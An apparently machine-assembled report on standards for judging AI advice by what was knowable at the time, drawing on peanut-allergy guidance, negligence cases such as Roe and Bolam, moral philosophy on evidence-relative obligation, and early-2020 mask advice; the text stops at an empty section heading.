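# Judging AI advice by what was knowable when it was given

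## What it means for advice to have been right when it was given

Expert guidance changes when medical bodies withdraw recommendations, regulators revise safety limits, or new trials overturn established practices. An AI system that answers questions on such subjects will sometimes give an answer that agrees with expert opinion at the time but conflicts with it later. Whether that answer was a mistake depends on the standard a reviewer applies, and people were arguing over the possible standards long before computers existed.

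In this report, the advice date is the day the AI gave the answer, and the review date is the day someone judges that answer, with whatever people have learned since. Accepted guidance is what official bodies or the relevant profession recommended on a given date. The evidence of the day is the studies and data that a competent searcher could have found on the advice date. A revision is any change in accepted guidance. It is also a reversal if a recommended practice turns out to be useless or harmful, or a rejected one turns out to be beneficial.

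Medicine often revises its guidance and keeps dated records of the changes, which makes the problem easier to see there than elsewhere. Advice on feeding peanuts to babies reversed completely in seventeen years.

### Peanuts, 2000 to 2017

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, published the policy statement *Hypoallergenic infant formulas* (Baker, Cochran and colleagues, 2000). It was mainly about formula milk, but it also gave a timetable for infants at high risk of allergy: no dairy products until age one, no eggs until two, and no peanuts, tree nuts or fish until three. A later side-by-side summary of the academy's positions, in *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction*, notes "no evidence presented" next to that timetable.

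Kusari, Han and Eichenfield (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*, trace the academy's reasons to indirect evidence from the 1990s. In one study, parents of children with peanut allergy were more likely to report having introduced peanut early, though they also had more reason to remember what they fed their child. Skipping peanuts seemed unlikely to leave anyone malnourished, so the academy judged that the possible benefit outweighed the risk. The three-year figure came from expert consensus. A year earlier, European societies had looked at similar evidence and recommended only five months of avoidance.

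In January 2008 the academy replaced the statement with *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease* (2008), which called the academy's earlier dietary recommendations "provisional" and found little evidence that delaying solid foods beyond four to six months prevented allergic disease. A European nutrition committee reached much the same view that month in *Complementary feeding* (2008). The academy withdrew its advice to delay but did not tell parents to start early, and, as *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines* notes, it offered no further guidance.

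Ten months later, *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence* (Du Toit et al., 2008) gave a reason to suspect that the old advice had been harmful. The study compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel, and found peanut allergy in 1.85% of the British children and 0.17% of the Israeli ones. At 8 to 14 months, the median Israeli baby ate 7.1 grams of peanut protein a month, and the median British baby ate none. Differences in age, sex, ancestry, social class or general tendency to allergy could not account for the gap. But the comparison was observational, and the team called for randomized trials, adding that "until such evidence is obtained, current recommendations should remain unchanged."

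One such trial, LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy), was already recruiting. Its results were reported in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015). Between December 2006 and May 2009, the investigators enrolled 640 infants at a single British site. All were at least four and under eleven months old and had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. The investigators pricked each child's skin with peanut extract and measured the raised bump. They put the 542 infants with no bump in one cohort and the 98 with a bump of 1 to 4 mm in another. They excluded 76 more whose larger bumps suggested an existing allergy.

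Within each cohort, the trial randomly assigned families either to avoid peanut until the child turned five or to feed the child at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, spread over three or more meals. Families knew which group they were in, but the main result did not depend on their reports, because nearly all the children ate a measured dose of peanut under supervision at age five.

Among the infants who had shown no bump, 13.7% of the avoiders and 1.9% of the eaters were allergic at age five. Among those with a small bump, the rates were 35.3% and 10.6%. Serious adverse events were about equally common in both arms.

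In August 2015 ten medical societies, including the American academy, issued interim advice that doctors should recommend peanut-containing foods for high-risk infants between four and eleven months old (Fleischer, Sicherer and colleagues, 2015, *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*). The formal US guideline followed in January 2017, after a public draft in March 2016. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) recommended peanut as early as four to six months for infants with severe eczema or egg allergy, with allergy testing strongly considered first. It suggested around six months for infants with milder eczema, and let the timing for other infants depend on age and family custom.

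### The same answer in 2005, 2010 and 2016

Suppose an adviser, human or machine, tells an American parent to keep peanuts away from a baby until the age of three because waiting lowers the risk of allergy. The baby has severe eczema and an older brother with a food allergy, and so counts as high risk under two different definitions. The American Academy of Pediatrics' 2000 statement defined high risk by an allergic parent or sibling, while the LEAP trial defined it by eczema or egg allergy. A baby who met only the academy's definition would fall outside what the trial tested. If the adviser gave this same answer in 2005, in 2010 and in 2016, was it correct each time?

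The trouble is that "correct" can mean at least five things here.

It can mean that the advice was true or, more strictly, that the claim behind it was true. Here the claim is that waiting lowers this child's risk. LEAP is strong evidence that this is false for babies like this one, and if it is false now, it was also false in 2005, because infant immune systems worked the same way then. The verdict on truth is therefore the same for all three years, though it depends on what people know at the review date and could change again. The exception is a baby with a large skin-test reaction, who may already be allergic. The 2017 panel wanted a specialist to manage such children.

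Advice can be right when given in the sense that it matched accepted guidance, but applying this test requires deciding whose guidance counts. In 2005, an answer that followed the American academy's guidance would have contradicted that of the European societies. In November 2008, British families were still avoiding peanut in line with their health department's recommendations, ten months after the Americans had dropped theirs. Experts also sometimes interpret the same document differently. Du Toit cited the Australasian allergy society's 2005 statement as current advice that might be promoting peanut allergy, while Chan, Cummings and colleagues (2014), in *Dietary exposures and allergy prevention in high-risk infants*, listed it among the statements consistent with the American academy's change of position.

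Whether the advice fitted the evidence of the day is a separate question, because guidance can go beyond the evidence or lag behind it. Chan and colleagues, writing for two Canadian medical societies, say that no convincing data supported the academy's timetable when it appeared in 2000. In 2015 guidance lagged behind the evidence. The interim advice came just over five months after LEAP was published, and the formal guideline nearly two years after. A doctor who recommended early peanuts to the parents of a high-risk baby in April 2015 had the support of a randomized trial but no new guidance.

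Judging advice also means asking whether it was reasonable given the information the adviser could reach. A family doctor in 2005 who had the academy's statement had little reason to doubt it. By 2010 a pediatrician with access to journals had no such excuse, but a grandparent relying on a leaflet from 2003 might have. The old rule persisted well after it was withdrawn. National Geographic's *Emerging pediatric allergy advice*, reporting on LEAP, noted that many parents still followed it.

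Last, the stated confidence may or may not have fit the evidence available at the time. "Waiting until three prevents peanut allergy" and "the academy suggests waiting, though no trial has tested it" both tell a parent to wait. The second described the state of knowledge in 2005 well, but the first was never justified.

| Verdict on "wait until age three" | 2005 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True? | No | No | No |
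| Matched accepted guidance? | Yes in the US; no by European guidance | No; withdrawn in January 2008 | No; interim advice recommended the opposite |
| Fitted the evidence of the day? | Weakly; indirect evidence and no trial | No; no support for delay and some signs of harm | No; a randomized trial pointed the other way |
| Reasonable given what the adviser could reach? | Yes | Only if the adviser could reach nothing after 2007 | Only if the adviser could reach nothing recent |
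| Stated confidence apt? | Only if tentative | Only if it admitted that delay had no proven benefit | No, unless it warned that the advice might be out of date |

In the 2005 column, the verdict depends on the row, because the answer was false and thinly supported but ordinary for its time. The 2010 column is less forgiving than it might look, because the academy had withdrawn the rule by then. But the guidance had not yet reached its 2016 position. As late as 2013, in a statement reprinted the next year, Chan and colleagues told Canadian doctors not to delay any food past six months, but also said that starting at four to six months "cannot be recommended at this time". An adviser who told parents in 2010 that nobody yet knew the best age would have done well on every row.

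Advice can also rest on a true claim without being justified when it was given. Someone who urged peanut butter at six months in 2005, on a hunch, was relying on a claim that LEAP later supported. But the advice went against American guidance for high-risk infants, and no study then available could have justified much confidence in it.

### Which dates matter for an AI answer

It is harder to determine what information an adviser could reach when the adviser is an AI system, because more dates are involved. The systems discussed here are language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train a language model by running a very large amount of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts that text well. After training, the numbers stay fixed. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers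 usually announce this date, and researchers have found ways to measure it.

A model that answers from training data alone produces its reply from those stored numbers, without opening a document. The numbers contain no clear record of which statement came from which year. If the training text includes eight years of web pages repeating the three-year rule and a smaller number withdrawing it, both sets of pages affect the reply.

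When a model can search, the software around it sends queries to a search engine and adds the text of the returned pages to the model's input. The model composes its reply from that text and what it learned in training. The system can therefore use information published up to the date of the advice, but only if it runs a search, the search returns the newer page, and the reply follows that page.

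An AI answer has five dates worth recording: the knowledge cutoff, the model's release, the advice date, the date of any revision, and the review date. Consider a hypothetical chatbot with a cutoff of December 2014. Its developer releases it in June 2015, a parent asks it about peanuts in July, the ten societies issue their interim advice in August, and a reviewer examines the answer in December 2026. From training data alone, the best answer it could give is roughly the Canadian one, that delay has no proven benefit and early feeding is still under study. That answer fits all the evidence up to the cutoff but misses LEAP, which had been public for more than three months at the model's release and about five months on the advice date. A search would probably have found the trial, but it could not have found the interim advice, which did not yet exist. People disagree about which of these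 dates should determine what the system counts as having known.

### Judging with the ending in view

The reviewer in 2026 has a further difficulty because they know the outcome. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias). They also tend to rate the same decision as worse if it happened to turn out badly (outcome bias). Psychologists have studied both biases in experiments.

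The peanut case invites each of them. To anyone who has read about LEAP, the British and Israeli figures from 2008 seem to settle the question, yet the researchers who collected them did not think them strong enough to change policy. Fleischer and colleagues report that, in the trial's pooled results, 17.2% of the children who avoided peanut were allergic to it at age five, compared with 3.2% of those who ate it. So more than four in five of the children who avoided peanut did not have the allergy, and a few of those who ate it did. Two families could have followed the same advice in 2005 and formed opposite opinions of the doctor who gave it.

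### Who needs a verdict

People judge old AI answers for different purposes, and there is no obvious reason why they should all need the same verdict. A user mostly wants to know whether to keep acting on the answer, which depends more on what is now known than on whether a mistake was excusable. A developer wants to know what to repair, and repeating withdrawn guidance is a different fault from reporting good guidance with too much certainty. Someone building a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with an answer key, has to decide whether "wait until age three" earns a mark, and whether that depends on the date in the question. A court may have to decide whether a person or company took enough care, which is a question about conduct.

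There are three candidates for the main standard for judging advice. The first is the evidence available at the time, whatever official bodies were recommending. The second is accepted guidance. The argument for it is that an adviser who follows such guidance has done what others could fairly expect. The third is how the advice turned out, either for the people who followed it or in the light of later and better studies. The 2010 and 2016 answers about peanuts fall short on all three. American guidance supported the 2005 answer, but the evidence at the time gave it very little support, and the later trial counts against it.

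## The view that advice should be judged by the evidence of its day

On this view, a reviewer should ask whether an answer was the best one to give, based on what a competent person could have found out on the day it was given. Later discoveries are irrelevant. A reviewer could therefore excuse a false answer, or fault a true one as careless. English judges took a similar position in a case about two paralysed men, and moral philosophers have defended the view with an invented case about three drugs.

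### Two operations in 1947

On 13 October 1947, Albert Woolley and Cecil Roe each had a minor operation at the Chesterfield Royal Hospital in England, one on a knee cartilage and the other for a hydrocele, a swelling around the testicle. *The Woolley and Roe case* (Maltby, Hutter and Clayton, 2000) describes them as healthy, middle-aged men. The same anaesthetist gave both men spinal injections of the drug nupercaine. The injections left both permanently paralysed from the waist down, and both sued for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

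The Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) explains what had gone wrong. Nupercaine came in sealed glass ampoules that were not sterile on the outside, so a needle that brushed the glass could carry infection into the spine. To prevent this, the hospital's senior anaesthetist had started soaking the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, and his junior colleague adopted the method. Phenol seeped into the ampoules used for Woolley and Roe through cracks too fine to see or feel. The junior anaesthetist, who gave both injections, knew that phenol leaking into an ampoule would be extremely dangerous and checked each one for cracks, but he did not know that a crack could let liquid through and still be invisible.

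A 1951 textbook was the first British publication to warn the profession of this. The trial judge found that ordinary competent anaesthetists in 1947 would not have recognized the risk, and the three appeal judges agreed that nobody had been negligent. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that by 1954 it would be negligent not to realize the danger. On his account, this accident first revealed the danger, so condemning the anaesthetist would have meant blaming him for not knowing something the profession learned only later, from the injuries to his two patients.

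The facts were less clear-cut than Denning's phrase suggests. Some hospitals that soaked their ampoules were already dyeing the disinfectant so deeply that one expert witness compared it to ink. The drug's manufacturer did the same, and American publications had mentioned colouring. Chesterfield tinted its phenol only pale blue or pale pink, to identify the solutions. The defence conceded that a deep dye would probably have exposed the leak.

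Lord Justice Somervell did not think this proved negligence. The anaesthetist had never heard of deep dyeing, the only British paper anyone had traced on soaking ampoules did not mention it, and he was entitled to rely to some extent on his senior colleague. Somervell also pointed out that asking a nurse to add dye would have taken one sentence, so the anaesthetist had every reason to ask if he had thought it might protect a patient. That is good evidence that he did not leave out the dye to save effort, but it does not settle whether he should have thought of it. He already knew that a leak could be catastrophic, and a dark dye would have guarded against both invisible cracks and visible ones he might overlook. A stricter court could arguably have found against him on the evidence of 1947 alone.

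Lord Justice Morris put the test more carefully than Denning. He said that the court should judge conduct in 1947 by "knowledge which then was or ought reasonably to have been possessed". Under the second half of that phrase, ignorance alone is no defence, but the phrase leaves open how hard people should have looked. A competent searcher in 1947 might have found the American publications, whereas the trial judge asked only what competent anaesthetists generally knew. *Roe* therefore strongly supports ignoring later discoveries, but gives weaker support for judging people by everything they could have found. On the second point it is closer to the Bolam test, by which English courts later compared doctors with responsible members of their profession.

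### One safe drug and two gambles

The ethical argument is bolder, holding that the right choice can be one the chooser knows is not the best available. Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, imagines a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Jill has read the literature carefully. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

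Nearly everyone agrees that she should prescribe drug A. Holly Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, reports the values that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman gave the possible results: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure, 0 for leaving John untreated and permanently ill, and −100 for death. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For drug B this is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25, and for drug C it is the same. The last column of the table is for the case where B is in fact the cure.

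| Option | Possible results | Expected value | Value in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Partial cure, for certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug B | Cure or death, equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug C | Cure or death, equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness, for certain | 0 | 0 |

Drug A is easily the best choice on Jill's evidence, but one of B and C is certain to bring 50 instead of A's 40. A reviewer who compared her choice with the best actual result would therefore mark it as an error whichever drug turned out to be the cure. Jill should still prescribe A, even though she could predict this before she wrote the prescription.

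A also comes out ahead on a wide range of other values. With the values used here, B would be the better choice only if Jill were more than about 93% sure that it was the cure. If a laboratory test could tell her which drug was which, she could count on a value of 50 instead of 40, so the test would be worth doing as long as the delay or discomfort it caused John counted for less than 10.

### Three senses of "ought"

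Philosophers disagree about how to describe what Jill ought to do. In the objective sense, she ought to do whatever is in fact best, which means prescribing B if B is the cure. In the evidence-relative sense, she ought to do what is most reasonable given the evidence available to her, which means prescribing A. In the belief-relative sense, what she ought to do depends on what she thinks the facts are. In Jackson's story, she ought to prescribe A in both the evidence-relative and belief-relative senses because she has read the literature correctly. If she misread it and became convinced that B was the cure, she ought to prescribe B in the belief-relative sense but still A in the evidence-relative sense.

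Derek Parfit defined three corresponding senses of "wrong", which are set out in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine. He thought we should use all three because otherwise "we and others may needlessly disagree". In *Is Moral Obligation Objective or Subjective?*, Zimmerman (2006) rejects the objective and belief-relative accounts and defends a version of the evidence-relative one. He thinks that a person deciding what to do is asking a single question, and that answering "objectively B, but subjectively A" doesn't help.

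Zimmerman's argument against the objective account starts from the premise that a conscientious person does not deliberately do what she believes is wrong. A conscientious Jill would prescribe A, although she knows that A is not the best drug. If "wrong" meant "not the best in fact", she would be deliberately doing wrong. Zimmerman concludes that "wrong" cannot mean this.

Zimmerman (2007) argues against the belief-relative account in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*. He says that if belief settled the matter, any act, however vile, would be right for someone who believed it was best, and conscientious people would have no need to investigate before acting. He adapts Jackson's case to illustrate that the right choice depends on the evidence a person has, not on what that person makes of it. A doctor driving to a patient can take a road that takes 30 minutes or choose between two others.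 One of those takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours because of roadworks, but the doctor does not know which is which. He ought to take the 30-minute road because the probabilities favour it, whatever he thinks about them. Someone who knew where the roadworks were ought to take the 25-minute road.

Objectivists reply that whether an act is wrong depends on the facts, while blame depends on what the person could have known. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Peter Graham describes a woman who flips a light switch to help someone find a wallet, with no way of knowing that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Objectivists say that she acted wrongly but is not to blame, much like someone who takes another person's identical coat by mistake.

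Jill's case is harder for objectivists, because they have to explain why she should choose an option that she knows is wrong. *Moral Decision Guides* (Smith 2022) attributes to Graham the reply that some wrongs are much worse than others, so a conscientious doctor will accept the small wrong of curing John only partly to avoid risking the great wrong of killing him. Smith objects that a theory based only on the actual facts contains no advice about risk, so Graham has to get that advice from a general theory of rational choice. Graham is untroubled by this kind of objection. He argues that people need logic to apply any moral theory, and he sees no reason why they should not also use a theory of rational choice.

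Smith does not accept Zimmerman's argument either, and responds with the case of a second doctor, Harry, who can treat a patient's tremor in two ways or do nothing. Harry knows the value of the worst possible result of each option, −30 for doing nothing and −110 and −160 for the treatments, but he has no idea how likely any result is. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry might still do nothing, to avoid the worst results. He would then knowingly do what is wrong on Zimmerman's account, just as Jill knowingly does what is wrong on the objective account. So if the argument from conscientiousness defeats the objective account, it defeats Zimmerman's too.

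This weakens the claim that the evidence-relative sense is the only proper one, but it weakens the case for judging advice by the evidence much less. Smith, Graham and Zimmerman all accept that a conscientious Jill would prescribe A. They dispute whether prescribing A was "wrong", and a reviewer does not have to settle that to say that an answer was false and that giving it was reasonable. Harry's case raises a more practical difficulty. Sometimes the evidence does not supply usable probabilities, as with peanuts in 2005, when there was no trial. A reviewer may then be able to say which answers were defensible, but not which one was best.

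### What this means for an AI answer

A reviewer who applies this standard to a chatbot has to reconstruct the evidence available at the time, decide which answers it supported and how strongly, and compare them with the chatbot's answer. The reviewer does not need to know what happened to the user. The reviewer also does not have to decide whether a language model has beliefs, which a belief-relative standard would require.

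Judgments made this way sometimes differ from official guidance. A chatbot that recommended early peanuts in April 2015, before the medical societies did, would deserve credit. One that flatly assured an American parent in 2005 that waiting prevents allergy would not, even though it was repeating the academy's rule. The same advice given more tentatively would be judged better, although the trial later contradicted it.

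The standard can also count against advice that turned out to be true. Suppose Jill asks a chatbot which drug to prescribe, it answers "drug B" with no evidence for preferring B to C, and B happens to cure John. In a similar example from Zimmerman, the doctor on the road tosses a coin, takes the fast route by luck and arrives early. The patient would be relieved, but Zimmerman thinks the patient could also reasonably be very angry, because the doctor wronged him by taking the gamble. A chatbot will also answer again, and if it guessed in a thousand separate cases like John's, about five hundred patients would die.

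An adviser can also explain the uncertainty, which is not among Jill's options. The best reply would recommend drug A and explain that either B or C is fatal and nobody can yet tell which. A reply that recommended A as "the most effective drug" would lead her to the same prescription for a false reason. If someone later worked out which drug was the cure, she would not know that the recommendation needed changing.

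### Does this excuse ignorance?

One worry is that the standard rewards advisers for not looking for evidence. An adviser who reads nothing has very little evidence, and may still give the best advice anyone could with so little.

Morris partly deals with this by counting what people ought to have known as well as what they did know. Zimmerman instead notes that people can affect what evidence they have, and so can have obligations to get more. The doctor may have had a chance to find out where the roadworks were, and may have been wrong not to take it. But once he reaches the fork without that information, he should still take the 30-minute road.

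So the search and the answer may need to be judged separately. Suppose the chatbot from the previous section, whose training data ended too early to include the LEAP trial, could have searched the web but did not. Its answer might still be a fair summary of the information it had. The fault would be that it did not search, or at least did not warn the parent that its information was more than six months old. A developer would want to know where the fault lay, because a system that searches too rarely needs a different fix from one that searches and misreads what it finds.

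The reply works only if the duty to look is demanding. In *Roe*, for example, the case against the Chesterfield anaesthetist is considerably stronger if anaesthetists in 1947 had a duty to keep up with American publications. People can also disagree about how much an AI system ought to have found, so those who agree that later discoveries should not count can still give opposite verdicts on the same answer.

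### What the injured person is left with

The other serious objection is that this view can leave people who were hurt without compensation. Woolley and Roe lost their appeal, although Denning accepted that someone at the hospital must have been careless, because the ampoules should not have cracked with proper handling. But the only harm that person could reasonably have expected was the loss of some anaesthetic, so the hospital did not have to pay for the paralysis that the carelessness had helped to cause.

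Denning acknowledged the "natural feeling" that the men should have compensation, but said that if hospitals and doctors were liable for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients' good. This is a reason not to treat every bad result as negligence, but it doesn't justify leaving injured patients without compensation, because a legal system can pay them through insurance, a public fund or liability without fault, in which nobody has to prove carelessness.

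Philosophers who judge conduct by the evidence can accept that whether someone is to blame and whether they owe compensation are separate questions. Zimmerman considers someone who borrows $100 and sends it back by the most reliable means available, but the money goes astray. He thinks the borrower has met the moral obligation, but he allows that in one sense of the word the debt remains until the lender has the money. Similarly, a company might owe something to a person harmed by its chatbot's advice, even if the advice was the best anyone could have given that day.

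A company might owe an explanation as well as money. Before he considered negligence, Denning held that the two men were entitled to say to the hospital, "Please explain how it has come to pass." The hospital and the anaesthetist had to answer, and they called leading specialists to help. A company that defended an old AI answer by the evidence of its day would need records to support its explanation, showing which version of the model gave the answer, whether it searched and what it found. Even if the evidence of 2005 excuses a chatbot for telling a parent to wait, it does not excuse the company for leaving that advice uncorrected after 2015. The company would therefore also have a reason to warn users who might still be relying on the old answer.

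## The view that advice should be judged by the accepted guidance of its day

On this second view, advice was right when given if it matched the accepted guidance on that date. A reviewer can look up what official bodies recommended in a few minutes, whereas reconstructing the evidence of a past day is slow, and two careful reviewers can reach different conclusions. Suppose the question is whether a chatbot could properly have told an American parent in 2005 to withhold peanuts from a high-risk baby. The reviewer can find the American Academy of Pediatrics' statement of 2000, see that the academy didn't withdraw it until January 2008, and pass the answer without examining the evidence behind it.

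### Why guidance makes a good yardstick

The convenience matters because reviewers cannot hold anyone to much with a standard they cannot apply consistently. Published guidance also gives developers fair notice of what reviewers will expect of their models, and users who doubt an answer can check it against the same document.

Guidance also reflects work that a reader of studies cannot easily do alone. The panel behind the 2017 peanut guideline had to decide whether feeding peanut early works, which babies should have an allergy test first, and which ones a specialist should manage. A model that relied only on the LEAP trial's headline result could correctly conclude that early feeding works and still tell the parents of an already allergic baby to start peanut at home.

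Another argument for this view is that a chatbot can give the same eccentric reading of a trial to millions of people. A doctor with such a reading passes it on to a few thousand patients, and another doctor's eccentric readings are probably different. Holding a chatbot to accepted guidance stops it from giving advice based on its own interpretation, and means that its advice changes when a publicly accountable body revises that guidance.

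This standard is weak when the accepted guidance rests on expert opinion with little evidence behind it. The academy's three-year rule came from expert consensus, but a reviewer who applies the standard still has to pass the 2005 answer. Defenders can reply that the academy was at fault, not the adviser. That seems right for a busy family doctor, but less obviously so for a system that can read the academy's references in seconds and find how little they support.

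### The Bolam test

The best-known form of this view comes from an English case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a voluntary patient at a mental hospital, had electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. The staff gave him no muscle-relaxing drug, did not restrain his body and did not warn him of the risks. The convulsions fractured his hip sockets, and he sued.

Doctors disagreed about both precautions. Many opposed relaxant drugs, and there was evidence that restraint could make fractures more likely. Most doctors did not mention a small risk unless the patient asked. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". The jury found for the hospital.

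The test measures a doctor's conduct against what doctors accepted at the time of the treatment, so later discoveries do not count, as in *Roe v Minister of Health*. The doctor needs the support of only a responsible minority, because a jury of laypeople is not qualified to settle a dispute that divides the profession. But McNair also said that a doctor may not "obstinately and pig-headedly" continue with an old technique once informed opinion has substantially turned against it. By analogy, a chatbot would pass if it followed either American or European advice on peanuts in 2005, but not if it repeated the three-year rule in 2016.

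### How courts stopped deferring to custom

American judges had already seen the danger of letting a trade set the standard by which it is judged. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, with which their masters would have heard the weather forecast in time to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios and left crews to bring their own.

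In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that the forecasts were too important to leave receiving them to the crew. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting something useful, so courts must in the end decide what care requires. If common practice defined reasonable care, an industry could avoid blame for neglecting a precaution as long as all its members neglected it.

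For decades most American courts exempted doctors from this reasoning, but the Supreme Court of Washington applied it to them in *Helling v Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959, mainly about her contact lenses. In 1968, when she was 32, they tested her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless and the damage was irreversible.

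*Helling* gives weaker support for overriding a profession's standards than *The T.J. Hooper* does. A test that is harmless in itself can still do harm through false alarms. If it wrongly flagged just one healthy patient in fifty, doctors would raise about 500 false alarms for each true case under 40, and each would lead to more tests or needless treatment. Perhaps the screening would still have been worthwhile, but the court did not calculate whether it was, and it considered only the case of a patient who had the disease.

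The state legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that tied the standard to the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. In *Gates v Jensen* (1979) the same court decided that the statute had not undone *Helling*, partly because legislators had replaced the word "practiced" with "possessed", and doctors can know more than they usually put into practice.

English judges moved later and more cautiously. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a two-year-old boy in hospital with breathing trouble. A doctor failed to come when nurses called her, and the boy's airway later became blocked, which led to cardiac arrest and brain damage. The doctor said she would not have put a breathing tube down his throat even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving the tube out would itself have been negligent. Five experts said a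 competent doctor would have used one, but the leading defence expert disagreed.

In *Bolitho*, the House of Lords kept the Bolam test but held that a judge need not accept an expert opinion just because a respectable doctor holds it. The opinion must have a logical basis, and the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The family lost the case, and the Lords added that a judge would very seldom be right to reject a competent expert's view on this ground.

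Chief Justice King of South Australia had put the worry more bluntly in *F v R* (1983), a case about what doctors must tell their patients. He said that professions may adopt practices that protect their members' interests or convenience and do nothing for clients. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped using the *Bolam* test for such cases. Doctors must now tell patients about the risks that would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, whatever other doctors usually disclose. Much of what people want from a chatbot is information of this kind, so *Montgomery* may be a better guide than *Bolam* to judging its answers.

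The most recent step came in the United States in 2024, when members of the American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its restatements summarize an area of law and often encourage changes to it. Under section 5, as summarized in the UNLV law school teaching supplement *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, customary practice informs the standard of care but does not determine it. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) explain in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that reasonable care now means the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians would regard as competent in comparable circumstances. In some cases a jury may find that the customary practice itself fell short of reasonable care.

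A restatement isn't binding in a state until its courts or legislature adopt it. According to the American Law Institute's notice about the article *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), which has the same title, the approved drafts are the institute's official position until it publishes the final text. There seems to be no published count of states that have adopted section 5. Aaron and colleagues expected adoption to vary in timing and degree, and warned doctors that many courts would continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice. In *The Quiet Demise of Deference to Custom* (2000), the legal scholar Philip Peters counted about a dozen states whose courts had already expressly refused to be bound by medical custom.

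This history weakens the accepted-guidance view less than it seems to, because custom and guidelines often differ. Custom is what practitioners usually do, whereas a guideline is what a panel recommends after reviewing the evidence. The restatement moves away from custom and endorses evidence-based guidelines, though it leaves open how to handle their uneven quality. Courts have mostly stopped deferring to unexamined habit. A guideline that comes with its reasons would usually pass the *Bolitho* test, but the academy's peanut timetable might not have, because it came with almost none.

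### Masks in early 2020

The first months of the COVID-19 pandemic tested official advice under much more pressure. On 29 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that healthy people in the community did not need medical masks, because "no evidence is available on its usefulness to protect non-sick persons". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) likewise recommended masks only for people who were ill and those caring for them. On 29 February the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote in the same message that masks were "NOT effective" in keeping the general public from catching the virus and that a shortage would put health workers at risk.

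The CDC changed its guidance on 3 April and recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not easily keep their distance. The WHO waited until 5 June to advise governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading widely and distancing was difficult. In the two months between, a chatbot in the United States could not have given advice that matched the guidance of both bodies.

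A fair amount of research was available. In February 2020 the CDC's own journal, *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, published a review by Jingyi Xiao and colleagues of randomized trials that had tested masks against influenza in the community. In their pooled estimate, people assigned to wear masks had 0.78 times the risk of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.20. The trials were compatible with masks cutting infections by about half or raising them by a fifth. Xiao and colleagues accurately reported no significant reduction, but that result fell far short of showing that masks do not work.

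The evidence that changed between February and April was mostly about how the virus spread. In late March, CDC investigators reported on a nursing home in Washington state where 13 of the 23 infected residents had no symptoms when tested. If many infected people do not know they are ill, advice that only the sick should wear masks will miss them. No large new trial of masks against COVID-19 had appeared, and the WHO said in June that high-quality direct evidence for masking healthy people was still lacking. The CDC and the WHO were revising a judgement about what to do under uncertainty, which they could reasonably do without a trial.

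Suppose someone asked a chatbot in early March 2020 whether to wear a mask to the supermarket. A better answer than a plain yes or no would have been that health authorities were advising against it, partly to save masks for health workers, and that trials had neither shown a clear benefit nor ruled one out. Saying that masks don't protect the public would have matched the Surgeon General's message but overstated the research. If the chatbot had told everyone to wear one, it would have anticipated the April guidance but gone beyond the trial evidence, at a time when hospitals were short of masks.

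The official message about masks combined a recommendation with a factual claim about their effectiveness. There was good reason to defer to the recommendation, since the authorities knew more about hospital supplies than any chatbot could and had to consider what would happen if everyone bought masks at once. But those reasons were not evidence for the factual claim. A reviewer who scores answers by accepted guidance needs to judge the two separately, or a model will get full marks for repeating a public-relations simplification as a scientific finding.

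### Two vaccine schedules

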